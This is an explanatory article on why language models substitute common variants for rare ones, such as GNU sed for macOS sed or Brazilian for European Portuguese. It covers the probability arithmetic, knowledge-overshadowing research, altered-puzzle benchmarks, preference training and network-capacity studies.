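# Why language models replace rare variants with common ones, and how to measure it

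## What counts as a rare variant, and what goes wrong?

Substitution, also called majority-variant collapse, is an error in which a language model gives a user the common form of something when they needed a less common variant. For example, a hotelier in Porto who asks for a note to guests might get it in Brazilian rather than European Portuguese, and a client in Glasgow might be given English law rather than Scots law. Language models learn from text in which some forms appear far more often than others. The wrong answer tends to be fluent and would have been right for somebody else, so a user who doesn't already know the right answer has little reason to doubt it. The error is easiest to see in software, where a wrong answer often fails at once.

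### One request, four answers

The program sed edits text from the command line. Linux normally comes with the GNU version, while macOS comes with one descended from BSD Unix. Suppose a Mac user asks a model for a command that edits `file` in place, without a backup, changing the first "a" on each line to "b".

On Linux the command is `sed -i 's/a/b/' file`. According to GNU's *Command-Line Options*, a suffix for a backup copy may directly follow `-i`, and without a suffix sed overwrites the original. On macOS the suffix is required, but an empty one (`''`) means no backup, so the command is `sed -i '' 's/a/b/' file`. Spinellis's *SED(1)* (2020), the manual page that comes with macOS 15.2, has an example in nearly this form.

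If the Mac user runs the Linux command anyway, sed takes the word after `-i`, which is `'s/a/b/'`, as the backup suffix. It then reads the filename as the editing command. For a file called file.txt, cloudstreet-dev's *Text Processing* shows the error "invalid command code f", where "f" is the first letter of the filename. In *sed usage*, a FreeBSD forum thread, the same mistake with list.txt produced an error about `l`, which is a real sed command, and one participant wrongly blamed the file's line endings.

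| Answer to the Mac user | On macOS | With GNU sed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sed -i '' 's/a/b/' file` | Makes the edit | Looks for a file named `s/a/b/` and fails | Correct answer |
| `sed -i 's/a/b/' file` | Stops with an error | Makes the edit | Substitution |
| `sed --in-place '' 's/a/b/' file` | Rejects the long option | Takes `''` as the whole script and fails | Blend |
| `sed -i '' 's/b/a/' file` | Runs, but makes the reverse edit | Fails | Unrelated error |

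A blend mixes forms of two variants and is correct in neither. Here, `--in-place` is GNU's long form of `-i`, while the separate pair of quotes is how the Mac version specifies no backup. The last row shows a different kind of mistake, because its swapped letters are wrong on any operating system. Counting every failed command on a Mac as a substitution would include this error and overstate the problem.

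In *Portable sed -i across MacOS and Linux*, Cook calls the difference in `sed -i` a minor nuisance for someone typing commands. It is more serious in a script, which will not work the same way on both systems.

### Variants, neighbors and cues

*Variants* are similar systems that meet the same need in different ways, such as GNU sed and the Mac's sed, European and Brazilian Portuguese, or US and Canadian tax law. A spreadsheet can also replace one letter with another, but it isn't a variant of sed because its formulas are too different from sed commands to be confused with them.

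When one of two similar variants appears far more often in a model's training data, it is the *dominant neighbor* and the other is the *rare variant*. The *frequency ratio* is the dominant neighbor's count divided by the rare variant's. If the data held 19 in-place commands in the GNU form for every one in the Mac form, the ratio would be 19. The *substitution rate* is the share of items needing the rare variant for which the model gives the dominant neighbor's answer.

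A *cue* is the part of the prompt that suggests which variant the user wants, such as "on macOS" or "in Scotland". Cues sometimes mislead. A report on WebKit Bugzilla, the browser engine's bug tracker, describes a developer who had installed GNU sed on a Mac so that it ran instead of Apple's version. A build script that used the Mac form, `sed -i .tmp`, then failed with an error that sed could not read a file called .tmp.

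A single name can also cover versions that behave differently, as "BSD sed" does for the in-place editing option, `-i`. In *Rationalizing sed -i/-I (in-place editing) argument handling*, Maste (2021) told fellow FreeBSD developers that a suffix after a space works only on FreeBSD and macOS. FreeBSD's *SED(1)* and Apple's manual both describe the argument as compulsory. On OpenBSD, a bare `-i` works, according to a participant in the *sed usage* thread. OpenBSD therefore matches GNU on this option, so "on BSD" is a poor cue for which syntax to use.

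Maste also pointed out that a suffix with no space before it works on all of these systems, so a user who does not mind a backup copy could type `sed -i.bak 's/a/b/' file` on any of them. A request that this command would satisfy cannot be used to detect a substitution, because the same answer is correct for every variant.

### Common in the world, rare in the data

Rarity in this sense means rarity in the training data, and popularity in the world is a poor guide to it. Windows is the clearest case. The web-traffic firm StatCounter estimated that in September 2026 Windows had 76.36% of the desktop market, Apple about 16.8% and Linux 4.54%, according to Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*. StatCounter samples page views and had to correct a large error in mid-2026, so the decimals are unreliable. But Windows clearly leads, and PurePC's *Windows 11 wciąż liderem* (2026)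 reports that it was still far ahead in October. Windows also led among professional developers in a 2025 survey that Galov cites, with 49.5% using it for work and 32.9% using macOS.

Material about the command line, by contrast, leans toward Linux. *OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes most benchmarks and tool interfaces for software agents (models that run commands and edit code themselves) as "Linux-centric". *unix-ctf* (2026) classes the main tests of shell skill, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, InterCode and AgentBench-OS, as fixed Linux benchmarks. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran its main tests of shell commands in a GNU/Linux container, repeated the analysis with BSD tools as a robustness check, and left out both Windows shells, PowerShell and CMD.

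Benchmarks show what developers test, and probably some of what they train for, but nobody outside the leading companies can count the sed commands in those companies' training data. We can only infer that GNU forms dominate there. The inference is fairly safe, since Linux runs most servers and much of the advice online is for people who manage them. The FreeBSD user in the forum thread had picked up the GNU form from an online guide of this kind.

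Test results show a similar tilt. In *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), the best models outperformed people at desktop tasks on Linux but trailed them by more than 25 points on macOS. A low score on macOS does not by itself mean that the models were giving Linux answers there.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The Linux and Mac commands diverge at a single step, right after `sed -i`, where the Linux command continues with the editing script and the Mac command with an empty pair of quotes.

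The probabilities come mostly from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out more or less random. The training program shows the model a passage and checks what probability p the model gave to the token that really came next. It then computes the *loss*:

loss = −log p

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30, so the loss is heaviest where the model gave the real text little chance. Then comes a *gradient update*. The gradient measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

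new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so an update that makes one token more likely in a given context makes the others, taken together, less likely. Most of the passages have no label for their variant. For example, a web page with a sed command may not mention the operating system.

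In *post-training*, developers train the model further on example conversations and ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, but it can strongly affect which of several possible answers the model gives.

The last step, called decoding, chooses a token from the probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose that, given the Mac user's request, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the GNU form and 0.3 to the Mac form. Greedy decoding then gives the GNU form every time, while sampling gives the correct Mac form about three times in ten.

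Many systems sample only from the more probable tokens. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on rare facts, that the correct token for a rare fact is often among the tokens this excludes. So a model can learn the right form and still never produce it.

### Default errors, override errors and knowledge gaps

Three people ask a language model for help. A hotelier in Porto wants a note about breakfast, which is *pequeno-almoço* in Portugal and *café da manhã* in Brazil. A Mac user wants a sed command that works on macOS. A fourteen-year-old in Glasgow wants to know whether they can make a will. The minimum age is 12 in Scotland and 18 in England.

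Suppose none of the three mentions a place or a system, and they get *café da manhã*, the GNU command and "no". These are *default errors*: the prompt has no cue, and the model assumes the dominant neighbor. If most people who ask about sed use Linux, the GNU form is the best single guess, and a human expert with no other information would make it too. The model needs more information about the user. The user can state the variant, a coding tool can detect the operating system and add it to the prompt, or the model can ask.

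Now suppose the prompts include "in European Portuguese", "on macOS" and "in Scotland", but the answers stay the same. These substitutions are *override errors*, which the model makes even though the prompt states the variant. Advising users to state the variant doesn't help, because they already have.

Users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, have described errors of this kind. *Cursor AI Uses Incorrect Command Separator in Agent Mode on PowerShell* reports that the agent kept joining commands with `&&`, which is normal in Linux shells but invalid in PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows. The user had put an instruction against it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. *Bug Report* says that the agent went back to `&&` a few interactions after learning the correct syntax from the rules and prompts. These individual complaints are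 evidence that override errors happen, but they don't show how often. A remedy has to give the cue more weight, for instance through training, or catch the wrong form before anyone relies on it.

A *knowledge gap* is a failure that occurs because the model never learned the rare variant's rule. The variant may be a word that people on a single Azorean island say but hardly ever write, a command option newer than the model's training data, or a by-law of one Scottish council. A clear cue cannot help, and neither can more attempts. Somebody has to supply the rule, either by putting the manual page or the statute into the prompt or by training the model on text that contains it.

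Reading the prompt is enough to tell default errors from override errors. Knowledge gaps are harder to recognize. A model that never learned the council's by-law may answer that it doesn't know it, but it may also give the rule from England, and the transcript then looks exactly like an override error. The agent's later behavior sometimes helps to identify the cause. In *The antigravity custom powershell causes the agent to make all sorts of errors*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complains that the agent runs Linux shell commands in PowerShell, fails, corrects itself and soon makes the same mistake again. Since the agent can correct itself, it has probably learned the PowerShell form, although the error message may have helped.

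### Rare facts with no close relative

Models are weak on rare facts of every kind, and substitution is a more specific problem. Badhe and colleagues use the term *long-tail knowledge* for low-frequency information in general, including obscure people, niche expertise, small languages and poorly digitized history. In their account, the expected gradient update from a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency in the training data, so a rare fact gets few updates, and later updates from common material can overwrite them. The model can then often lower its loss by predicting something generic. For example, it may describe a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant because most people there were.

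If a model has not retained the birth year of a minor French engraver who appears in two documents, it may decline to answer, or it may give 1741 on one attempt and 1756 on the next. No specific wrong year competes with the true one. The Mac's sed command does have a specific competitor, a well-formed command that does the same job on another system, and a model that gets the request wrong is likely to give that command instead. Scattered errors therefore suggest a missing fact, while errors concentrated on the competitor suggest substitution.

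The other difference is between absolute and relative frequency. There is plenty of European Portuguese text, including newspapers, novels and decades of parliamentary debates, but a model can learn from a great deal of it and still favour the more common Brazilian Portuguese. The two problems overlap. The council's by-law is rare in absolute terms and also has a close relative in English law, and Badhe and colleagues include in their long tail the tendency of models to fall back on the dominant language when a text mixes two. But the same treatment can affect the two problems differently. Doubling all the training data in the same proportions would give the engraver four documents instead of two but leave the ratio of Brazilian to European Portuguese unchanged.

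## Why does training on unequal data favor the common variant?

A model favors the variant that was more common in its training data unless the prompt gives strong enough evidence for the rarer one. The evidence needed depends on how many times more often the common variant appeared than the rare one.

### The odds

Suppose a model's training data hold 5,000 passages with the GNU form of an in-place sed command and 100 with the Mac form, a frequency ratio of 50:1. The prompt contains a cue, and the model treats that cue as 20 times more likely to appear with the Mac form than with the GNU form. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

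odds of the dominant form = frequency ratio ÷ strength of the cue = 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5

Odds of 2.5:1 are a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%. The cue has lowered the probability of the GNU form from 98%, but the GNU form is still more likely. A cue would have to favor the Mac form by more than 50:1 to make it the more likely one, and by 4,950:1 to reduce the chance of a substitution to 1%.

Decoding can make this worse. Sampling gives the Mac user the wrong command 71% of the time, and greedy decoding gives it every time. Many systems sample at a low *temperature* T, which makes the choice less random by raising the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of the wrong command rise from 2.5 to 1 to 6.25 to 1, a probability of 86%. Drawing five answers and keeping the most common one also gives the wrong command 86% of the time.

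The same amplification helps once the cue is strong enough. At 60:1, the GNU form falls to 45%, so greedy decoding gives the Mac form every time. A modest change in the cue's weight can therefore change every answer.

An experiment in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) shows this kind of arithmetic in real models. A user needs a car cleaned at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but people walk for most errands of 100 meters. The experiment measured the natural logarithm of the odds of "walk" against "drive", a scale on which evidence adds instead of multiplying. It compared the car wash with a coffee shop at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. The need to bring the car lowered the log odds by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model, which means it divided the odds of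 walking by between 7 and about 24,000. Six of the seven models still preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. This is a less serious failure than ignoring the words "on macOS", because the prompt only implies that the car is needed.

### When the cue settles the matter

A model can correctly treat a cue as 20:1 evidence for the rare variant and still favor the common one. If 40% of 100 Mac passages and 2% of 5,000 GNU passages mention a Mac, the cue appears in 40 Mac passages and 100 GNU passages. A perfect predictor, meaning one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, would then give odds of 2.5:1 in favor of GNU.

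If the cue never appears with the GNU form, its strength is infinite and no frequency ratio can outweigh it. "Use the sed that comes with macOS" is close to such a cue, although people sometimes post the wrong command under those words. A perfect predictor would almost always continue with the Mac form. So if a model has learned the Mac form and still gives the GNU one, it is underusing the cue.

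McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, put the point generally. Finding the most probable output for an input is equivalent to maximizing

P(input | output) × P(output)

When a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so how common an answer is should not matter. But a trained model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several answers remain possible, and P(output) helps decide between them. The argument requires only that the model behave as if it computed the two factors separately.

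### Why training tolerates the error

Making better use of an underused cue lowers the model's average loss only slightly, so training may not correct the underuse, even though the loss is high whenever the model gives the real next token a low probability.

A model that has learned the 50:1 ratio but ignores cues gives the GNU form a probability of 50/51 every time. Its loss is about 0.02 on each GNU passage and 3.93 on each Mac passage, but the average is only 0.097 because Mac passages are so rare. Learning to use a decisive cue can therefore reduce the average loss at this token by at most 0.097. If the two forms were equally common, it could reduce the loss by 0.69, about seven times as much.

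Learning the cue also lowers the loss only at the token where the commands diverge. If a choice like this came up once in 100,000 tokens, the average loss would fall by about a millionth. Learning many other patterns would lower it more. Training still slightly favors learning the cue, so a model that sees enough Mac examples can learn it.

The loss also doesn't change sharply at the point that matters to the user. Raising the probability of the Mac form from 49% to 51% lowers the loss on a Mac passage only from 0.71 to 0.67, but under greedy decoding it changes the answer from always wrong to always right.

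### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how fast the error grows with the imbalance. *Knowledge overshadowing* is the paper's term for frequent knowledge suppressing less frequent knowledge that shares its context.

They consider two groups of true statements, a popular group with m members and a less popular one with n. Every statement has a *shared context*, some *distinguishing tokens* and an answer. In the sed example, the shared context might be "to edit a file in place with sed on", the distinguishing tokens "Linux" or "macOS", and the answer the command. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains the rare group's distinguishing tokens and the model gives the popular group's answer. Since the prompt states the variant, this is an override error. They measure it with three quantities:

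- The recall rate, RR, is the probability of the popular answer when the prompt has the popular distinguishing tokens.
- The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability of the popular answer when the prompt has the rare distinguishing tokens.
- The relative hallucination rate is R = HR/RR.

If a model gives the GNU command for 90% of Linux prompts and 45% of macOS prompts, then R = 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. Dividing by the Linux rate adjusts for how well the model learned the popular answer, since it can't substitute an answer it never learned. R doesn't adjust for how well the model learned the rare answer, so a high R may partly reflect gaps in that knowledge.

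The law relates R to two ratios. Relative popularity, P = m/n, is the frequency ratio. Relative length, L, is the length of the shared context plus the distinguishing tokens, divided by the length of the distinguishing tokens alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one token and the shared context is six, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A model that completed this sentence with "Kim Jong Un" had in effect lost the word "singer". The fitted formulas are:

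R = α log(P/P_c), with L held fixed

R = β log(L/L_c), with P held fixed

The constants α, β, P_c and L_c come from the data. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Zhang and colleagues report a third formula of the same form for model size, in which larger models overshadow more.

To fit the formulas, they trained models on statements made of randomly drawn tokens, so they could control every frequency exactly. P ranged from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1. They describe this as pretraining from scratch, although their appendix describes the Llama-2-7B run as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The size of the corpus is also unclear, because the main text gives 19.6 million tokens and a table gives 1.96 million. The sample counts can't resolve the discrepancy, since the appendix lists 11,800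 synthetic samples but its recipe yields at least 19,800. Either way, the corpus is tiny compared with Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens.

Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned models with 160 million to 13 billion weights on English tasks that included the times and places of invented events, negation and simple logic, and used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict R. The average relative error was 8.0%, so where the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be off by about four percentage points.

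That is a close match, but the rates in an earlier paper by the same group suggest some caution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reported these values of R, in percent:

| Training data | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places of events | Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
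| Times of events | Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Times of events | Pythia-410M | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Random tokens | Pythia-1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |

The rate rises with the ratio in every row. For places, it rises roughly with the logarithm of the ratio. For random tokens, it rises 41 points at the first step but fewer than five at the last, because it is already close to 100%. At 100:1, the rates range from 26% to nearly 100%. Even within one model, Llama-2-7B, the rate at 10:1 was 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on the times of events. The later paper's 8.0% may therefore depend on how closely its tasks matched the synthetic data.

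The 2024 experiments also tested whether repeating the rare condition in the prompt would make the model less likely to overlook it. On random tokens at 100:1, repetition lowered Llama-2-7B's error rate only from 96.1% to 94.7%. At 10:1, the error rate rose from 56.3% to 60.4%.

### From random tokens to real variants

Nobody outside OpenAI can count GPT-4o's training data, so Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the prompt instead. Their short prompt put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the physics thought experiment in which a cat has an even chance of surviving, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened. GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. When a longer version listed the dead cat among the other contents of the box, GPT-4o answered 50%. "Dead" was now a smaller part of the prompt, as the law for L requires. But the longer prompt also resembled the famous version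 more closely, so this single pair of prompts can't show which change caused the new answer.

They also examined OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. When asked for outstanding male nurses, it named soccer players and a woman. The corpus count was 112,177 to 5,124 in favor of women, or about 22:1. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, it named Einstein, although the imbalance there was only 1.6:1. These cases show the error in a model trained on ordinary text, but a handful of illustrative prompts can't show how often it occurs. The Einstein answer also suggests that something besides frequency can weaken a cue, since models can easily miss words such as "not".

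The design of the controlled experiments limits how far their numbers generalize. Each training set contained one rare statement, and the experimenters raised P by adding popular ones, so a ratio of 100:1 meant 100 popular statements and 1 rare one. The ratio of GNU to Mac sed examples might also be 100:1, but with thousands of Mac examples, and the law doesn't show whether the rate would be the same.

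The second feature is the cue. In one sample from the location task, five unrelated events all have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth, about a toy company moving its headquarters from Paris to London, has the answer "Istanbul". Nothing in the sixth event points to Istanbul, so the model has to memorize the pairing. The cue "on macOS" appears in front of many different commands and means much the same thing each time, so a model has many more chances to learn it. This should make real variants easier to keep apart than the experiments suggest.

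Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, that the model overgeneralizes the popular pattern. They derive an upper bound on the model's error on new examples of the popular group:

error ≲ training loss + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

The complexity term measures how easily the model could fit random noise, μ shrinks as L grows, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound falls as the number of popular statements (m) or L increases, and the measured R rises under the same conditions.

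The parallel is suggestive, but the bound doesn't explain the law. It covers only prompts about the popular group, and a model could become excellent at Linux commands without getting worse at Mac ones. The bound contains m but not n, so it can't explain why the ratio matters. Its last term falls with the square root of m, whereas the law is logarithmic. The 2024 paper has more direct evidence for overgeneralization, though it is still a correlation. Substitutions became more common as the gradients from different training examples agreed more closely, which is a sign that the model is learning one general pattern.

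The experiments show that unequal data can produce override errors even when every training statement is true, and that greater imbalance makes these errors more frequent. They don't give a formula for predicting the substitution rate from a real frequency ratio.

### Rare versions of a task, with the rule stated

In 2023, *Embers of Autoregression* reported a related weakness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common online. The prompt always gave the size of the shift and a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, even though a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3.

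GPT-4 scored 80% at sorting into alphabetical order but 32% at sorting into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times less common in web text. Sorting numbers served as a control, since ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

A model can fail at a rare task without substituting a more common one. When GPT-4 failed on a shift of 8, it produced a fluent but unrelated English sentence, whereas decoding the message with a more common shift would have given gibberish. Its mistakes in Pig Latin, a word game that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds a syllable, look more like the sed errors. Versions of the game differ in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. Told to use "-hay", GPT-4 wrote "ofhay" correctly but also wrote "inay" and "artay", mixing in the more common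 "-ay" version.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One asked for addition in base 9, where 14 + 26 is 41 instead of 40. Another used an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. They also asked simple questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, to check that the models understood the new rules. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals.

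*Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, have since closed much of the gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave the 2023 tasks to an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and found similar scores on common and rare versions. o1-preview scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, which GPT-4 got right 3% of the time. The difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with *i*. Even when scores on the two versions were equal, o1-preview sometimes wrote far more intermediate text for the rare one.

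### Famous puzzles with a different answer

Altered puzzles come closer to showing substitution, because their wording nearly matches a famous puzzle's and the famous answer is now a specific wrong answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small changes. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all become the same color. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

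Every model did worse on the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and the older GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also rewrote the trivial version with a new setting, such as football fans in place of chameleons, and kept the logic. The percentages of correct answers on those 64 were:

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
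|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All the models improved when the problem stopped looking like the famous puzzle, so inability to do the reasoning can't explain all of the errors. Annotators traced many wrong answers to the famous puzzle. On 22 of the 97 trivial problems, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that puzzle's.

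A model can even discard the cue while reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which a breeding pair normally produces a growing population. In this version, the pair is "permanently infertile". A non-reasoning model correctly answered that the population would stay constant. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, interpreted the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

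More recent models still make the error when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People averaged 50.5% and 80.5%, so the altered questions were not simply confusing.

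Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memorization didn't make the error inevitable, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Claude scored 34.6% on the altered versions and Gemini scored 86.0%.

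### How preference training can sharpen the skew

All this starts from the probabilities that a model learns from text. Developers then change those probabilities in preference training, the part of post-training in which raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the standard mathematical description, the model seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its earlier probabilities. For two competing answers, the best solution is:

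new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

A small β allows large changes in the odds. The formula moves them toward the Mac form if raters know that form is right and reward it, but toward the common variant if raters favor text because it is typical. A rater who uses Linux may try the Mac command, see it fail and give it a low rating. A Brazilian rater may find *pequeno-almoço* odd even though the prompt asked for European Portuguese.

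The effect depends on what raters find typical. Suppose their preference follows the model's own probabilities for that prompt, so that the reward contains a term α log p. Training then raises the old odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, odds of 2.5 become 6.25. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would give the same odds, but here the change is in the weights. The most likely answer stays the same, so greedy decoding gives the same output as before, but sampling produces the rare form less often.

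A preference for whatever is common overall, regardless of the prompt, is more harmful. Suppose the model uses the cue well and gives the Mac form 2:1 odds over the GNU form. If the raters' preference for familiar commands triples the odds of the GNU form, the GNU form becomes more likely by 1.5:1, and greedy decoding always picks the wrong form instead of the right one.

This derivation rests on assumptions about raters and doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice. The puzzle and riddle experiments tested finished models, so they can't separate the effects of preference training from those of pretraining. A direct test would give one model the same prompts, with the variant stated, before and after preference training.

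## What happens inside the network when a rare variant competes with common material?

A network has limited capacity, and training uses it for the patterns that lower the average loss most. Recent work explains fairly well why a network may fail to retain a rare rule, but less well why a network that has retained the rule sometimes still gives the common answer.

### How a network allocates its neurons

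Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyzed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It learns a mixture of tasks through one shared layer of N neurons, where N is the network's *width*. Each task has a frequency, which is its share of the training examples, and a set of *features*, the separate pieces of information that the network needs to do the task well. A feature's strength is the amount by which the task's loss falls once the network captures it. The feature's *utility* is then:

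utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A network of width N provably reaches its lowest average loss by capturing the N features with the highest utility. The main feature of a rare task therefore competes for space with the minor features of common tasks.

Take two equally complex tasks, each with four features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task supplies 92% of the examples and the rare task 8%, a frequency ratio of 11.5:1. The utilities are:

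| Feature | Strength | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Third | 1/9 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 0.0575 | 0.005 |

A network of width 3 learns the common task's first three features and nothing about the rare task. Replacing the third of these with the rare task's first feature would cut the rare task's loss by 70% but raise the average loss by 0.022, so training works against the exchange. A network of width 4 also learns the rare task's first feature, because this lowers the average loss by 0.08, while the common task's fourth feature would lower it by only 0.0575. The narrower network would have learned the rare task's first feature too if that task had supplied more than 10% of the examples.

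Longer training doesn't help a network learn a task it has no room for. Huang and colleagues trained networks of various widths on 32 tasks, and the losses closely matched the predictions. When they extended training from 100,000 steps to a million, the networks still did about as badly as guessing the average on the tasks that had not fitted. A network can learn a simple task before a more frequent but more complex one, because a simple task concentrates its utility in a few features.

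### How common tasks undo rare ones

The ranking shows the end point of training but doesn't explain how a network retains a pattern it sees only once in several hundred examples.

In the simplified network, a common task changes the weights only through the part of it that the network has not yet captured. Huang and colleagues call this part the residual, and it equals the total utility of the missing features once the others are fully in place. They prove a ceiling on the common task's updates:

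size of the common gradient ≤ 2 × √(highest common utility × residual)

With two of the common task's features in place, the residual is 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.77. The ceiling falls to 0.46 with three features and to zero with all four. A wide network therefore reaches a stage where common examples hardly change it, and what it learns from a rare example can survive. In a narrow network, the two tasks keep competing for the same neurons, and common examples undo the rare task's update before the next rare example arrives. This is *gradient interference*, which is related to the catastrophic interference that makes networks forget an old task while learning a new one.

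The smallest case is a single neuron that serves two tasks. After one update from the rare task and G updates from the common one, about e^(−2ηG) of the rare task's progress remains, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, 82% remains after 10 common updates but only 14% after 100.

The spacing of rare examples should therefore matter even when their total number stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little of the task from each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for the next batch to build on.

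### The test in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo language models. They trained models of five sizes, labeled 4M to 4B parameters (the "4M" model actually has about 7 million), on up to 210 billion tokens of the Dolma corpus. To this training text they added examples of an invented task that is unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

The two tasks, comparison and modular addition, both used 100 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two tokens and had to produce one of two labels to show which had the larger value. In "address analyze pony", for example, the label "pony" meant that "address" had a lower value than "analyze". In modular addition, the model saw two tokens and had to produce the token whose value was their sum, minus 100 if the sum reached 100. The model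 trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and was tested on the other half, so it would fail the test if it only memorized its examples.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest, the training data contained one example every ten batches, or about every 42 million tokens. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies too low for smaller ones and also did better on the unseen pairs. In modular addition, only larger models trained on the task relatively often learned the general rule.

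The advantage of larger models depended on how frequent the comparison task was in training. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of every size had about the same loss on the task once they reached the same general language loss, though smaller models took longer to get there. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued to improve.

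Huang and colleagues varied the spacing between examples while keeping their overall frequency equal, from one every batch to 10 every 10 batches and so on up to 100 every 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but models trained with longer gaps had a higher loss on the task, again as expected.

They also tried to observe the interference directly in the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. For each batch, they measured the cosine similarity between the direction in which ordinary text pushed these neurons and the direction that would most improve the task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the 1B model, it was 0.00008 ± 0.02, so ordinary text had almost no effect on the task. In the 20M model, it was 0.10 ± 0.09 and varied widely from batch to batch.

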